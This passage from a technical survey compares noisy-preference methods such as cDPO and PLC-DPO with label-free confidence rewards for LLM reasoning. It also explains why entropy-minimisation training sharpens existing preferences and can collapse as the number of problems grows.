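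Other researchers disagree about whether cDPO's soft labels are useful. *C2-DPO* credits soft labels with stopping the model from drifting ever further from its starting point. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an example in which cDPO fits the preference data accurately but ends up favouring low-reward replies. It proposes keeping the direction of DPO's update but shrinking its size when the preference is close to a tie. *ROPO* (2024) argues that neither cDPO nor rDPO is noise-tolerant in most cases, and proves for cDPO that noise can change which model has the lowest loss. As the average targets above show, this happens because flipping 20% of the labels lowers the best value for p from 0.8 to 0.68.

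All these methods apply one noise rate to a whole dataset, but people also disagree because some pairs of replies are equally good. The right target for such a pair is [0.5, 0.5], while the right target for a clear preference is [1, 0], and no single epsilon can produce both. For each pair, *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probabilities that the recorded preference is correct, flipped or really a tie, and uses a confidence gate to limit which corrections affect training. This applies label correction to preferences, with the same risk of confirmation bias if the estimates are wrong.

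### Rewarding confidence without any labels

In 2025 several groups trained language models, without labels, to be confident in their own answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this idea in the later stages of language model training. The usual method for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. The new methods replaced the checker with a measure of the model's own confidence.

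Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the reward. For a solution of T tokens, where p_i is the predicted distribution for token i, it is

$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

Minimising the entropy of a model's predictions is the confidence penalty with its sign reversed. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which instead rewards the average over tokens of KL(u‖p_i), where u is the uniform distribution and p_i is the model's predicted distribution for token i. This is the label smoothing penalty with its sign reversed.

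Unlike dividing the logits by a temperature, rewarding a model for confidence can change its answer. The model may reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, and the reward favours chains that leave it confident. If confident chains are more often correct, accuracy rises. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a solution.

The table compares five rewards on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, giving average accuracy, in percent, over five sets of mathematics and science questions.

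| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8 |
| Random rewards | 52.8 |
| Agreement with the model's majority answer | 55.9 |
| Intuitor | 55.5 |
| Negative entropy | 57.7 |

Random rewards achieved about a third of the gain that the entropy reward did. The entropy reward's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, a set of only 30 competition problems. Without AIME, both methods average about 65%.

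For every test set except GSM8K (school mathematics), which has separate training questions, the model trained on the test questions without their answers. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward by ten points for one model, Mistral. For the other five models the difference was a point or less, and the format reward did better for three of those five. Most of the five already scored at least 85%, which left little room to improve. There is stronger evidence that the entropy reward helps on questions a model has practised on than that it improves reasoning in general.

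### Where the gains stop

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed after a few updates with the entropy reward, producing the same character whatever the prompt. Repetitive text has low entropy, so the reward encourages it. Prabhudesai and colleagues had improved an instruction-tuned model of the same size with an entropy reward, so the starting model seems to matter. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), models improved only if their entropy was initially high. Continued training then made them overconfident. They used fewer linking words that start a new line of reasoning, and jumped to conclusions.

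He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern. Suppose that the reward goes to solutions that give the model's majority answer, and let m be that answer's current share of the probability. If the model adjusts fully to the reward, the share becomes

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With a β of 1, a share of 0.40 grows to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction, and He and colleagues argue that other confidence rewards also sharpen whatever the model initially prefers.

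In one experiment, a small Qwen model trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more certain. In longer training on about 17,000 problems, majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but then its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after around 1,000 steps. The entropy reward led to repetition, and the total probability reward led to very short answers.

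So in this setting confidence helped mostly because the model already had the right answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the same two conditions for entropy minimisation to be informative: the model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. The effect of sharpening can also carry over between problems. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems whose most rewarded answers were mostly wrong, it began to solve two others it had previously got wrong.

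### Why more problems can make it worse

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In ordinary noisy-label learning, by contrast, more data helps the correct majority of labels outweigh the errors. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the collapse with a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, such as a general preference for a particular answer. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each answer and leaves more time for a small shared bias to grow, until the model gives every problem the same answer.

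For problems with two possible answers and three sampled solutions each, a shared bias grows only while the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79%. Let F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) be the average pull towards the preferred answer, where p is that answer's initial probability. F is largest at the 79% boundary, where it is 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the critical number of problems is about

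$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)}$$

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem. If λ is 0.1, a model that starts at 55% collapses with more than about 190 problems, and one that starts at 70% needs about 1,900. A model that starts above 79% never collapses.

This helps reconcile the findings about initial entropy. *No Free Lunch* found that uncertain models can gain the most from sharpening. They also collapse most easily. The guarantee for confident models holds only in Ding's simplified model, because a real network's features change during training. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. A bonus for spreading answers evenly across the batch also stabilised the shared preference for one answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

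He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a proof, because these do not weaken as the model grows more confident. But correct rewards don't ensure that the model's confidence is reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy can collapse even when a checker verifies every answer, and that the models with the most severe collapse were the worst calibrated.
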